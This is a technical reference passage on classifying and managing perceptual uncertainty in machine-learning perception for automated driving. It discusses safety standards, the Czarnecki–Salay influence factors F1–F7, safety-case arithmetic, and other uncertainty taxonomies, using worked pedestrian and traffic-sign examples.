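# Classifying and managing perceptual uncertainty in machine-learning perception for automated driving

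## Perception components and how their safety is argued

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Engineers usually divide it into perception, planning and control. The perception component turns sensor data, such as camera images and radar returns, into a description of the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is standing still at the kerb 18 metres ahead. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre based on that description, and control software carries it out through the steering and brakes. An error in the description can therefore cause a crash even when planning and control work correctly.

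Each automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developers intend it to function. Developers may restrict it to divided highways, or to dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. A claim that a perception component is safe applies only to that domain. Good results on a sunny highway are very little evidence that the component will work on a village street in snow.

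### From recordings to a trained model

Developers mostly build perception components by supervised learning. They collect many examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a program until its outputs match those answers, so nobody writes rules for recognising a pedestrian. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) outline this process for driving, starting with the concept the component has to detect. They define a pedestrian as a person within the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. The attributes relevant to driving include the person's pose, extent, motion and activity.

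Once the concept is settled, a team drives sensor-equipped cars through the kinds of situations in the ODD and records the sensor data. Human labelers then mark the recordings, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian. Developers treat these labels as correct and call them the ground truth, although a label is only what a labeler could make out in the recording. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, typically a neural network, until its outputs on the training recordings are close to the labels. In testing, the developers run the model on recordings kept out of training and count how often its outputs agree with the labels. They then install the model in vehicles, where it processes scenes that nobody labels. Czarnecki and Salay assume that the model's parameters stay fixed once it is installed.

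Such a model typically makes four kinds of error. It may fail to detect a pedestrian (a missed object), report a vehicle where there is only a shadow (a false object), classify a cyclist as a pedestrian (a wrong class), or place a parked van half a metre from where it stands (a wrong position). Detectors usually give each candidate object a score and discard candidates below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false objects but adds missed ones, so developers cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting it. False objects can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

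How much error is tolerable depends on what is being perceived and on the situation. Czarnecki and Salay contrast slight road roughness, which matters for comfort, with a large pothole, which matters for safety. A 20 cm position error that makes no difference for a distant truck may matter a great deal for a cyclist whom the car is overtaking.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), is the car industry's established safety standard. It covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. These malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out, or systematic failures, such as a programming mistake that recurs in every car of a series. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often situations occur in which people are exposed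 to it, and how well a driver could control the hazard. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Combinations below A are labelled QM, for ordinary quality management.

A perception component can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. The chip can work, the code can do exactly what its programmers intended, and the network can compute precisely the function that training produced, but that function may still fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall.

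ISO (2022) addresses this case in a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Under this standard, a hazard requires both a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the developers specified or in what the technology can do, such as an uncommon road sign missing from the specification or a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in the driving scenario that activates the weakness. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes because its automatic emergency braking system classifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the system classify this sign, on this stretch of highway, as a vehicle.

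ISO grants that one could call such an insufficiency a systematic fault, but it keeps the two apart because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it. For a learned perception function, that assumption is in doubt. The remedies also differ. Engineers can add a redundant chip to protect against a random hardware failure, but they have to search for the conditions that trigger an insufficiency, and those conditions may not occur until after years of driving.

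ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same function. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), all at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyse a hypothetical hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. The perception software wrongly places a car on a motorway when it is on a similar-looking road nearby. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The team rate the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, the exposure as low and the event as normally controllable. Under ISO 26262, these ratings result in QM, which means no integrity level is assigned. Under ISO 21448, the remaining risk must be evaluated for any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero, and the team assumed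 for the sake of discussion that this risk was too high. The case is good evidence that a function rated QM can still need further safety analysis, but it doesn't measure how often such components cause harm.

Neither standard explains in much depth how a model comes to have its weaknesses. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard. It adds a causal model of errors in AI systems, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on datasets, testing and monitoring after release. ISO acknowledges that AI applications vary too widely, and the techniques change too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles that each project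 can use to build its own safety argument. It focuses on machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most camera perception uses.

All three documents are due to change. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. In October 2026 it registered the first parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as new projects. The same month it opened a ballot on a draft of the next edition of ISO 26262. That draft explicitly excludes the nominal performance of systems from its scope, so how well a working component perceives is still left to the other two documents.

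### A claim and its evidence

The argument that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to each project is what safety engineers call a safety case or an assurance argument: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use as an example the requirement that a component locate hazardous objects to within 20 cm, together with a limit on how often it may miss that tolerance. A small safety case around this requirement could look as follows, with invented figures that are far laxer than any real safety target:

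- Claim: within the ODD, the component places hazardous objects more than 20 cm from their true position in at most 2% of cases.
- Assumptions: the ODD description lists the objects that occur there, and the sensors deliver data of the specified quality.
- Evidence: on 10,000 labelled test objects, the position was off by more than 20 cm in 145 cases, or 1.45%.

The evidence appears to support the claim by a wide margin, but a reviewer would still question the accuracy of the labels. Labelers marked the positions of the test objects by hand, and if those positions are off by up to 10 cm, an apparent error of 20 cm could be a real error of 10 to 30 cm. The reviewer would also ask whether a mattress on the carriageway counts as a hazardous object, and whether the test recordings included the situations in which the component performs worst.

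Each unanswered question of this sort is an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that lowers confidence in a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. A deficit does not imply a defect, since the component may meet the 2% limit without its developers knowing that it does. More work, such as a second round of labelling with a more precise instrument, can close some deficits. Engineers have to record each remaining deficit at the point in the argument that it weakens and judge how much it matters.

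### Why a test score does not state performance on the road

The reviewer's last question, about the choice of test recordings, is the most damaging. Suppose that 9,500 of the 10,000 test objects come from daylight recordings and 500 from night recordings, and that the component misses the tolerance for 1% of objects by day and 10% by night. That makes 95 failures by day and 50 by night, a failure rate of 1.45%. If the cars then operate where 40% of the objects they meet are met at night, the failure rate on the road is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. This is more than three times the test result and well over the limit, even though the model is the same and the test contained no mistake.

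Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in operation, and let e(x) be 1 if the component's output violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. The failure rate on the road is the sum of p(x)·e(x) over all inputs. The test gives (1/n)·Σ e(xⱼ), the average over n recorded samples. Apart from chance variation, the two are sure to agree only if inputs appear in the test set in the same proportions as on the road. Burton and Herd make the same comparison formally and conclude that nobody can fully characterise p for a task as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation that depends on assumptions about how often the triggering conditions occur.

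A larger test set does not fix this. For 145 failures in 10,000 samples, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 1.7%. A hundred times as many samples with the same share of night scenes would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still exclude the true figure of 4.6%. Burton and Herd separate doubt about how precisely a team has measured something from doubt about whether the measurement bears on the claim. Statistics can express the first, but the second is partly a matter of judgement, which no confidence interval captures. Reweighting the results by day and night would correct the example because the developers know which condition matters and how common it is. They cannot reweight for a condition they have never thought of, and a test set that contains no instance of it will not reveal the problem.

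### The measurement view

Metrology, the science of measurement, faced a similar difficulty long before machine learning. Accuracy is the closeness of a measurement to the true value, so calculating it requires knowing the true value. The field's reference work is *Evaluation of measurement data — Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), known as the GUM and issued by the JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. As Czarnecki and Salay explain, the GUM treats accuracy as a qualitative notion because the true value is generally unknowable. A laboratory can instead estimate uncertainty, the spread of values it could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given its observations and other knowledge.

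Repeated readings from a laser rangefinder pointed at a wall scatter by a centimetre, which is a random effect. Calibration shows that the instrument also reads 5 cm too long, which is a systematic effect, so the technician subtracts 5 cm. This removes the known bias, but the correction is itself uncertain because the technician knows the reference length only to within a centimetre and calibrated the instrument on a warmer day. The GUM requires the laboratory to identify and assess every such source of uncertainty, random or systematic, in the procedure, the instrument and the particular measurement.

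Czarnecki and Salay propose to apply the same discipline to all perception tasks, including those that measure no physical quantity. They use "perceptual uncertainty" to mean the limited knowledge that perception yields about the true state of the world. This uncertainty can be written as a probability distribution over possible states, such as 0.9 for "standing still" and 0.1 for "stepping into the road". Each probability expresses how credible a state is given everything known about the perception setup. Some components output such a distribution, while others output a single best estimate, and engineers have to work out from test results how far to trust that estimate. The distributions also need checking because, as Burton and Herd caution, the probabilities that a neural network outputs may not match how often it is right.

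ISO 21448 supports the premise that the true state cannot be known. In a note to its definition of a scene, ISO observes that a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation, and that on a real road a car or a human driver has an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it. The analogy with metrology is weaker when it comes to combining uncertainties. The GUM gives a formula for combining the separate contributions to a measurement's uncertainty into one figure, but Czarnecki and Salay have no equivalent for perception and leave measuring each source's effect to later work. On their account, the test-set score is one observable quantity among several, and engineers have to assess it together with the sources of uncertainty behind it. Czarnecki and Salay name seven such sources, from ambiguity in the concept of a pedestrian to differences between development and operation.

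## The seven influence factors of Czarnecki and Salay

The seven sources of uncertainty come from a short position paper that Czarnecki and Salay, both at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published in September 2018 in the proceedings of the SAFECOMP workshops on computer safety. They report no experiments. They trace the steps from the idea of a pedestrian to the output of a working detector and attach each source to one or more of those steps. They start from a diagram they call the perception triangle.

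### The perception triangle

The corners of the triangle are a concept, the real-world situations in which it occurs, and the sensory data those situations produce. Czarnecki and Salay loosely adapted the triangle from the semiotic triangle, which relates a word, the thought behind it, and the thing it refers to.

The first side of the triangle, the concept's semantics, maps the concept to the situations and picks out every pedestrian on every road. The second side, the sensory channel, is the path from the objects in a situation to the camera or radar. The third side, interpretation, leads from the sensory data back to the concept, as when an algorithm turns an image into a description such as "pedestrian, standing, speed 0". Perception consists of sensing followed by interpretation, so it runs in the opposite direction to the semantics, from something on the road to the concept.

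Czarnecki and Salay want the component's specification to name the concept and list the states to perceive, along with features that could make perception harder within the ODD, such as clothing, illumination, occlusion and crowd density. A performance specification then states the detection range, permitted uncertainty and permitted delay for each kind of scenario.

Supervised learning requires two such triangles, one for development and one for operation. Nobody can write down the full mapping from "pedestrian" to all possible situations, so the development team uses a finite set of examples instead. Human labelers do the interpreting in development, and the trained model does it in operation. The concept and the trained model carry over from development, but the situations are new, and even the camera is usually a different unit from the one that made the recordings.

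### F1 to F7

Czarnecki and Salay attach seven influence factors to the parts of these two triangles.

| Factor | Definition | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | Different people can interpret the definition of the concept differently. | Expert review, or statistics on labelers' disagreements together with their comments |
| F2 Development situation and scenario coverage | The situations used for training and testing cover the specified concept and ODD only to some degree. | Coverage and frequency statistics over additional labelled features, plus field testing to discover unforeseen situations |
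| F3 Situation or scenario uncertainty | The structure of a scene can hide part of the state that the component has to perceive. | Distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter, with tests of their effect |
| F4 Sensor properties | A sensor captures only part of the relevant information in a scene. | Sensitivity studies on properties such as range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | Labelers can disagree about a recording or make mistakes. | Existing methods for comparing and combining several people's labels |
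| F6 Model uncertainty | Developers do not know exactly what the model has learned or what it will decide. | Confidence estimates while the model runs, for example from Bayesian deep learning |
| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | Situations and sensors in operation may differ from those in training. | How often a novelty detector flags an input on the road |

The measures for F6 and F7 work while the car is driving. For F6, a Bayesian neural network gives a spread of predictions for one image, and a wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. For F7, Czarnecki and Salay describe an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. It should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error marks an input as novel.

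F2 and F7 are easy to confuse. F2 concerns how well the development data match the specification, and F7 how well they match the actual road. If the specification omits people on electric scooters, the data can cover everything in it and still lack scooter riders, who appear on the road every day.

The passage on F2 also contains a slip. Czarnecki and Salay write that perceptual uncertainty "will be reduced" if relevant situations are missing or too few, but the sense requires "increased". For example, a detector whose developers never recorded a wheelchair user gives less reliable information about wheelchair users. The factor's name may have caused the slip, because F2 is a degree of coverage, which should be high, whereas conceptual and labelling uncertainty should be low. A reader who takes the sentence literally could treat a network's high scores on a kind of scene absent from its training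 data as a sign that the gap does no harm.

### How one ambiguity spreads

The factors affect one another. If the definition of a pedestrian is vague (F1), developers cannot tell which situations they need to record (F2), and labelers interpret the same image differently (F5). Occlusion and distance (F3) or a coarse sensor (F4) make a recording hard for labelers to read, which also increases labeling uncertainty (F5). Gaps in coverage (F2) affect perception on the road by increasing model uncertainty (F6). Czarnecki and Salay do not explicitly link F5 to F6, but the link follows from their statement that F6 depends on the training data, which include the labels.

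F3 and F4 therefore cause errors both during development and in operation. A parked van that hides a child's legs can lead to a bad label during development, and a similar van can hide a child from the finished detector. Later work traces such errors back to physical causes. For example, *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) traces a missed vehicle to glare from sunlight shining into the camera.

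A person pushing a bicycle across the road is not riding it, so Czarnecki and Salay's definition seems to make them a pedestrian. Public datasets differ on how to classify such a person. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a set of labelled laser scans, defines anyone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle as a bicyclist. *InfraParis* (2023), a set of 7,301 finely labelled images, includes people pushing bicycles in the class "person", along with people standing next to a bicycle with both legs on one side of it.

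SemanticKITTI also has no separate class for riders, because a single laser scan contains too few points to distinguish a rider from the vehicle. Here a sensor limit (F4) shaped the concept (F1), a link that Czarnecki and Salay do not list.

If a team doesn't decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the ambiguity will affect almost every later step. Developers who think of such people as cyclists will not look for them when collecting pedestrian scenes, and their coverage statistics for pedestrians will show no gap (F2). Some labelers will mark such a person as a pedestrian and others as a cyclist (F5). At 50 metres the bicycle frame may hide the feet, so even a labeler with a clear rule cannot apply it (F3 and F4). The model then trains on contradictory labels for similar images, and its scores may be split between the two classes (F6). If the vehicles later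 operate near a pedestrian zone where cyclists have to dismount, such cases will be more common than they were in the recordings (F7).

It is easy to count the same problem under two factors. Czarnecki and Salay propose disagreement between labelers as the measure for F1, and it is also the obvious measure for F5. Suppose two labelers go through 200 images of people with bicycles and disagree on 60. A team that enters 30% under each factor and adds the figures counts those 60 images twice. Suppose the team then adopts the InfraParis rule, and the same labelers repeat the task and disagree on 12. The unclear definition probably accounted for about 48 of the original disagreements, and carelessness or poor visibility for the rest. Without a formula for combining the factors, it is safer to record a problem once, under the earliest factor that explains it, and to note where else it shows up.

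### A requirement as a bound on uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay derive the safety requirements for perception from a hazard analysis of the situations in the ODD. Each requirement names a fact that the component has to establish and limits how uncertain the result may be. Their paper contains no numerical example, but Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a set of slides from 2019, gives two for the lane in front of a car:

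- The component correctly classifies whether something obstructs the lane and gives its distance to within 5 cm, at α = 10⁻⁹, for 100% of the time within the ODD conditions.
- The component correctly classifies the obstruction as a vehicle or a static object, and gives its distance to within 25 cm and its velocity to within 0.5 m/s, at α = 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time within the ODD conditions.

Czarnecki calls α a confidence level, but its values are so small that it makes sense only as the tolerated probability that the true state lies outside the stated bounds.

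The two requirements work together because the component can report a set of credible states instead of a single best guess. An action then counts as safe only if it is safe for every state in the set. If the component cannot distinguish a moving car from a fallen crate, it reports "lane obstruction", and the planner must choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing to a stop before reaching the obstruction. This is presumably why the finer classification only has to succeed 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, the car drives more cautiously than it would with better information.

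The scheme builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes perfect perception and sets formal driving rules, such as a minimum following distance. Salay, Czarnecki and four co-authors published the extended version as *PURSS* (2020). In the slides, a misperception is irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in both the true and perceived states. For example, mistaking a standing pedestrian for one walking very slowly may not change what the car can safely do.

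Czarnecki does not say whether α applies to a camera frame, an hour or an encounter, though the choice greatly affects how many errors it allows. If it applies to each frame and the camera delivers ten frames a second, 10⁻⁴ allows an error about every 17 minutes, while 10⁻⁹ allows one about every three years of continuous driving. A team would need about three billion independent, error-free frames to support 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence through testing alone. That is more than 83,000 hours of recordings, and the real requirement would be far higher because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The team would also need reference distances considerably more accurate than 5 cm.

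Czarnecki concluded in 2019 that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the levels collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in reducing risks further ahead. The slides also describe out-of-distribution detection, which the 2018 paper proposes for F7, as far from useful in practice.

### Open work and a common form of entry

Czarnecki and Salay state that their framework leaves three tasks open: measuring each factor's effect, controlling the factors, and identifying the argument structures and types of evidence that would support a claim about perceptual uncertainty in a safety case. For F3, F4, F6 and F7, measurement should continue in operation. Controlling a factor could mean eliminating it, reducing it or limiting its consequences. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) later supplied an argument structure that connects misperceptions to crashes.

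Czarnecki and Salay do not try to prove that seven factors are enough. The best reason to think so is that the factors cover the main steps in the two triangles, but this reason holds only to the extent that the triangles match how a project actually works.

From here on, each source of uncertainty has an entry with five fields, a format original to this reference. Czarnecki and Salay mainly cover "source" and "measure", and the other fields correspond to work they left open.

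- **Source:** the factor and how it arises in the project.
- **Measure:** the quantity that indicates how large the problem is.
- **Mitigation:** what the developers do about it before deployment.
- **What remains:** the residual gap, described precisely enough for someone to check it again later.
- **Claim affected:** the claim in the safety case that the gap weakens.

The running example is a camera-based pedestrian detector for a city vehicle that drives only in daylight and no faster than 40 km/h. At that speed the vehicle travels 11 metres during a one-second reaction time and needs another 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The detector therefore has to detect a pedestrian in the vehicle's path from more than 21 metres away. Driving only in daylight rules out night scenes, but the detector still has to handle low sun, deep shade and rain, and the developers still have to decide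 when dusk begins.

For this detector, the entry on pushed bicycles could look as follows, using the invented figures from above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F1: the definition of a pedestrian does not explicitly cover a person pushing a bicycle. |
| Measure | Two labelers disagree on 60 of 200 images. |
| Mitigation | The team counts anyone walking beside a bicycle as a pedestrian and relabels the images. |
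| What remains | The labelers still disagree on 12 images, and the rule does not cover a person scooting with one foot on a pedal. |
| Claim affected | The detector misses no more than the permitted share of pedestrians. Some pedestrians may be absent from the count because their label is "cyclist". |

### The assumptions against practice in 2025 and 2026

Czarnecki and Salay assume supervised learning, human labelers and a model that does not learn in operation. The triangle also requires a perception output that engineers can compare with the concept. The running example meets all four conditions, but many current systems do not.

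The assumption about learning in operation has held up best. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving in recordings from the company's robotaxi fleet. Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in simulation and deploys a new version only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The evidence for an old version doesn't automatically apply to its successor. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where a model receives rewards and penalties for its actions, so the training is not purely supervised.

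Pre-trained models make F2 and F6 harder to assess. Waymo trains one part of its driving model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to draw on its knowledge of rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a research driving model, starts from a vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) that had already received further training on 3.7 million visual question-and-answer samples. Such broad training may well fill gaps that a driving dataset leaves open, but this is difficult to demonstrate because a team can compute coverage statistics only for data it can inspect.

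Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, describe this difficulty for language models that turn spoken commands into vehicle control. A carmaker that takes such a model from an outside laboratory does not control the model's data or training, so it cannot trace the safety evidence from data collection to testing, which is expected as good practice in the industry. Their case study concerns voice commands, so it is only indirect evidence about perception. The objection is also weaker for a company that trains the underlying model itself. A carmaker that buys a model can measure F2 for the data it adds, but F2 remains largely unknown for everything before that.

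Of the seven factors, labelling has changed the most since 2018. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) treats drawing boxes by hand as the traditional method, and *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) presents a way to train detectors without ground-truth labels. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) includes automatic labellers in the company's regular improvement cycle.

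The factors that influence F5 still do so after this change. *AutoExpert* (2025) notes that general-purpose models fall short in driving because the object definitions used there require a nuanced understanding, so F1 affects F5 even without a human labeler. According to *Drones as Annotators* (2026), the extent of a partly hidden object is ambiguous for an automatic labeler too, a fully hidden object leaves no evidence, and distance adds to the difficulty. An automatic labeler is also a trained model, so it has coverage gaps and model uncertainty of its own.

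Automatic labeling weakens the usual measure of conceptual uncertainty, disagreement between labelers, more than it weakens the links between factors. An automatic labeler that treats every pushed bicycle as a ridden one produces no disagreement, however unclear the concept is, so developers need some human judgement for comparison. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA combined automatic labels with a human-verified share of roughly 10%. It also had another AI model, GPT-5, grade the automatic labels, and found that the grades agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. These labels describe driving decisions and their causes rather than objects, but they are also subject to conceptual uncertainty. NVIDIA doubts that 100% agreement is a well-defined target, since causes in complex scenes are ambiguous and human labels contain errors.

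End-to-end driving systems are harder to fit into the framework. Training optimises the whole path from sensor data to a planned trajectory or steering command for the final driving task. Such systems can still have a distinct perception stage. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many influential systems keep structured intermediate representations, such as maps of occupied space. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, which can still have separate modules.

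Waymo trains its model in this way but has it output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Engineers can compare those objects with the actual scene, so all seven factors apply. They do not fit the system completely, however, because the planning part also receives embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no preassigned meaning. A correct list of objects does not show that the embeddings are adequate. Guan and colleagues caution more generally that correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe action.

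*Alpamayo-R1* departs further from the triangle. The model outputs a written explanation, a coarse description of the manoeuvre and a trajectory for the next six seconds. The explanation may mention a pedestrian, but the model does not list objects with measured distances, so a requirement such as "within 25 cm" cannot be applied. F3, F4 and F7 remain relevant because a van can hide a pedestrian from any camera-based model and a misaligned camera affects every such model. F2 and F6 now concern the whole driving task, and F1 and F5 concern the right manoeuvre instead of the right object class.

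NVIDIA therefore evaluates the driving. In simulation, *Alpamayo-R1* had a 35% lower off-road rate and a 25% lower rate of close encounters than a version that predicted only trajectories. These figures are relevant to safety, but one cannot tell from them whether a close encounter occurred because the model failed to detect a pedestrian or because it planned badly. Guan and colleagues describe this difficulty of locating failures as a general problem of joint training, and they find that the public evidence for the safety of these systems is still mostly benchmark results.

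One response is to check every proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's cars do this with a separate validation layer, which tests the trajectory against physical limits, traffic laws and the risk of collision. Waymo warns that purely end-to-end systems risk becoming black boxes, but it has a commercial interest in this argument, since competitors such as Wayve promote simpler designs. The check also relies on information about where other road users are, and that information is still subject to perceptual uncertainty.

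Safety cases for these models have so far included little analysis of where perceptual errors come from. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, build a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images and written instructions. They concentrate on whether the model accepts safe instructions and rejects dangerous ones, and treat the correct processing of camera images as a single goal. Engineers could use the seven factors to divide that goal into questions about data, scenes, sensors and labels. Without an explicit description of the surroundings, though, they could use the factors to look for causes of bad driving but could not set a bound on perceptual uncertainty and test whether the model meets it.

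## Other classifications and how they line up

Czarnecki and Salay sort perceptual uncertainty by the point where it enters a project. Other researchers sort it by how engineers can estimate it, by the kind of ignorance behind it, or by the weaknesses of deep neural networks that cause it. The schemes overlap a good deal, but some problems prominent in one are absent from another.

### Layers of uncertainty around a model

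The smallest of these schemes has three parts. Kläs and Vollmer published it in the same workshop proceedings as the seven factors. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) presents the parts as layers of an onion, with model fit at the core, data quality around it and scope compliance on the outside. Each layer accounts for uncertainty that the layers inside it leave out. The recurring example is a model that recognises traffic signs in camera images.

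Model fit covers the errors a model makes on good images from the setting its developers intended. Developers estimate it from the error rate on test data, with a confidence interval. Some of this error is bias, which arises when the model is too simple for the task, and some is variance, which arises because the training data are limited. A more complex model has less bias but more variance, so developers look for a balance. Some error remains whichever model they choose.

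Data quality covers the additional errors that poor inputs cause, such as images with low resolution, bad light or poor focus. It equals the error observed in a test situation minus the error that model fit explains. For example, if the model misreads 0.5% of signs in clear images and 4% in images taken in rain against a low sun (invented figures), data quality accounts for 3.5 percentage points of the error in the second group. To measure this, developers need test images whose quality they have recorded. Very poor images are rare in a representative sample, so Kläs suggests adding artificial weather and lighting to existing images.

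Scope compliance is the probability that the model is working within its intended scope. Developers can define that scope by time, place and subject matter, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. On an American road, the model is outside this scope even if the image is perfect. It can also end up outside the scope in Germany, because traffic signs change. In 2017 alone, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 of them. Software can monitor the known limits of the scope, and novelty detection may catch departures that nobody anticipated.

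An "uncertainty wrapper" estimates the two outer layers while the vehicle is driving. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a version in which one part can compare the car's GPS position with the boundaries of the intended area, and another uses a decision tree to estimate the chance of an error from the quality of the current image. The wrapper then combines the two estimates into one figure for that image.

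There is good reason to keep this estimate outside the recognition model. Kläs points out that knowing an image has low resolution does not help a model recognise the sign in it, so training tends to discard that information. But the information is very useful for judging how far to trust the model's answer.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, turn the layers into a calculation for a safety case. Their component decides whether an image shows a stop sign. The dangerous failure is missing a stop sign without warning the rest of the system that the answer may be wrong. They set the permitted probability of this failure at 0.002 and require 99.99% statistical confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the model must therefore miss fewer than 149.

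This limit is valid only if the car never leaves the intended scope, which is public streets in Germany. In practice it may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Let p_test be the upper bound on the failure probability from the test, and p_out the probability that the model is working outside its scope. Nobody can test representatively on the infinitely many inputs outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model fails on all of them:

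p_fail ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out

The example uses a p_out of 0.0005. The test must then show a failure probability of at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. On the same 100,000 images, this lowers the number of misses allowed from 148 to roughly 105. If p_out reached 0.002, even a test with no misses would not be enough.

The calculation is therefore very sensitive to p_out, which is also its least certain term. Kläs and colleagues suggest deriving p_out from records of where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed, and they let p_out grow over time. They concede that statistics alone will usually not suffice and that teams will need suitably pessimistic expert estimates. The formula has the advantage of making the estimate explicit, whereas quoting only the test result in a safety case implicitly sets p_out to zero.

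### Randomness, lack of knowledge and complete ignorance

In the 2020 conference paper *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch instead treat uncertainty as a property of the models that developers use to understand a system and its surroundings. They distinguish three types, which they illustrate with the example of a universe of two planets.

An astronomer who repeatedly records the positions of two planets can estimate the probability of finding either one in a given region of space. The spread of this distribution is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness within the chosen model, and further observation will not remove it. Because the astronomer has made a limited number of observations, the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones. This is epistemic uncertainty, a known lack of knowledge, which shrinks with each observation. The planets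 may also depart from every prediction because a third planet, missing from the model, is pulling on them. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model leaves out something relevant in this way.

The aleatory part depends on the choice of model. If the astronomer uses Newton's laws and knows the starting positions and velocities exactly, the same two planets involve no randomness. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they associate epistemic uncertainty with an inaccurate model and ontological uncertainty with an incorrect one. They treat surprise at new behaviour as a sign of ontological uncertainty.

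They combine these types with four means of dealing with uncertainty, which they adapt from an established taxonomy for faults in computer systems:

- Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for example through a simpler architecture or a narrower ODD. The daylight pedestrian detector's developers use it when they exclude night driving.
- Removal reduces the uncertainty through analysis during development or through observation of vehicles in the field.
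- Tolerance lets the system cope with the uncertainty that is still there, for example through sensors with overlapping fields of view or a network that reports when it is unsure.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is present and how much will occur later, which helps a company decide whether to release a product.

The three types of uncertainty and four means of managing it give twelve combinations, some much more promising than others. Gansch and Adee put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. They consider tolerance a poor defence against ontological uncertainty, since engineers can build into a system only what they know, and they recommend observation in the field instead. They still want some tolerance in every system, because prevention and removal will not be enough on open roads. They work out only removal in detail, through a safety analysis that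 covers all three types.

### A network with a place for unknown objects

That analysis uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a random variable and the arrows represent conditional probabilities. A camera classifier is designed to recognise cars and pedestrians. Gansch and Adee assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something its developers have not considered. They then state how likely each result is for each kind of object:

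| Actual object | Prior probability | "Car" | "Pedestrian" | "Car/pedestrian" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

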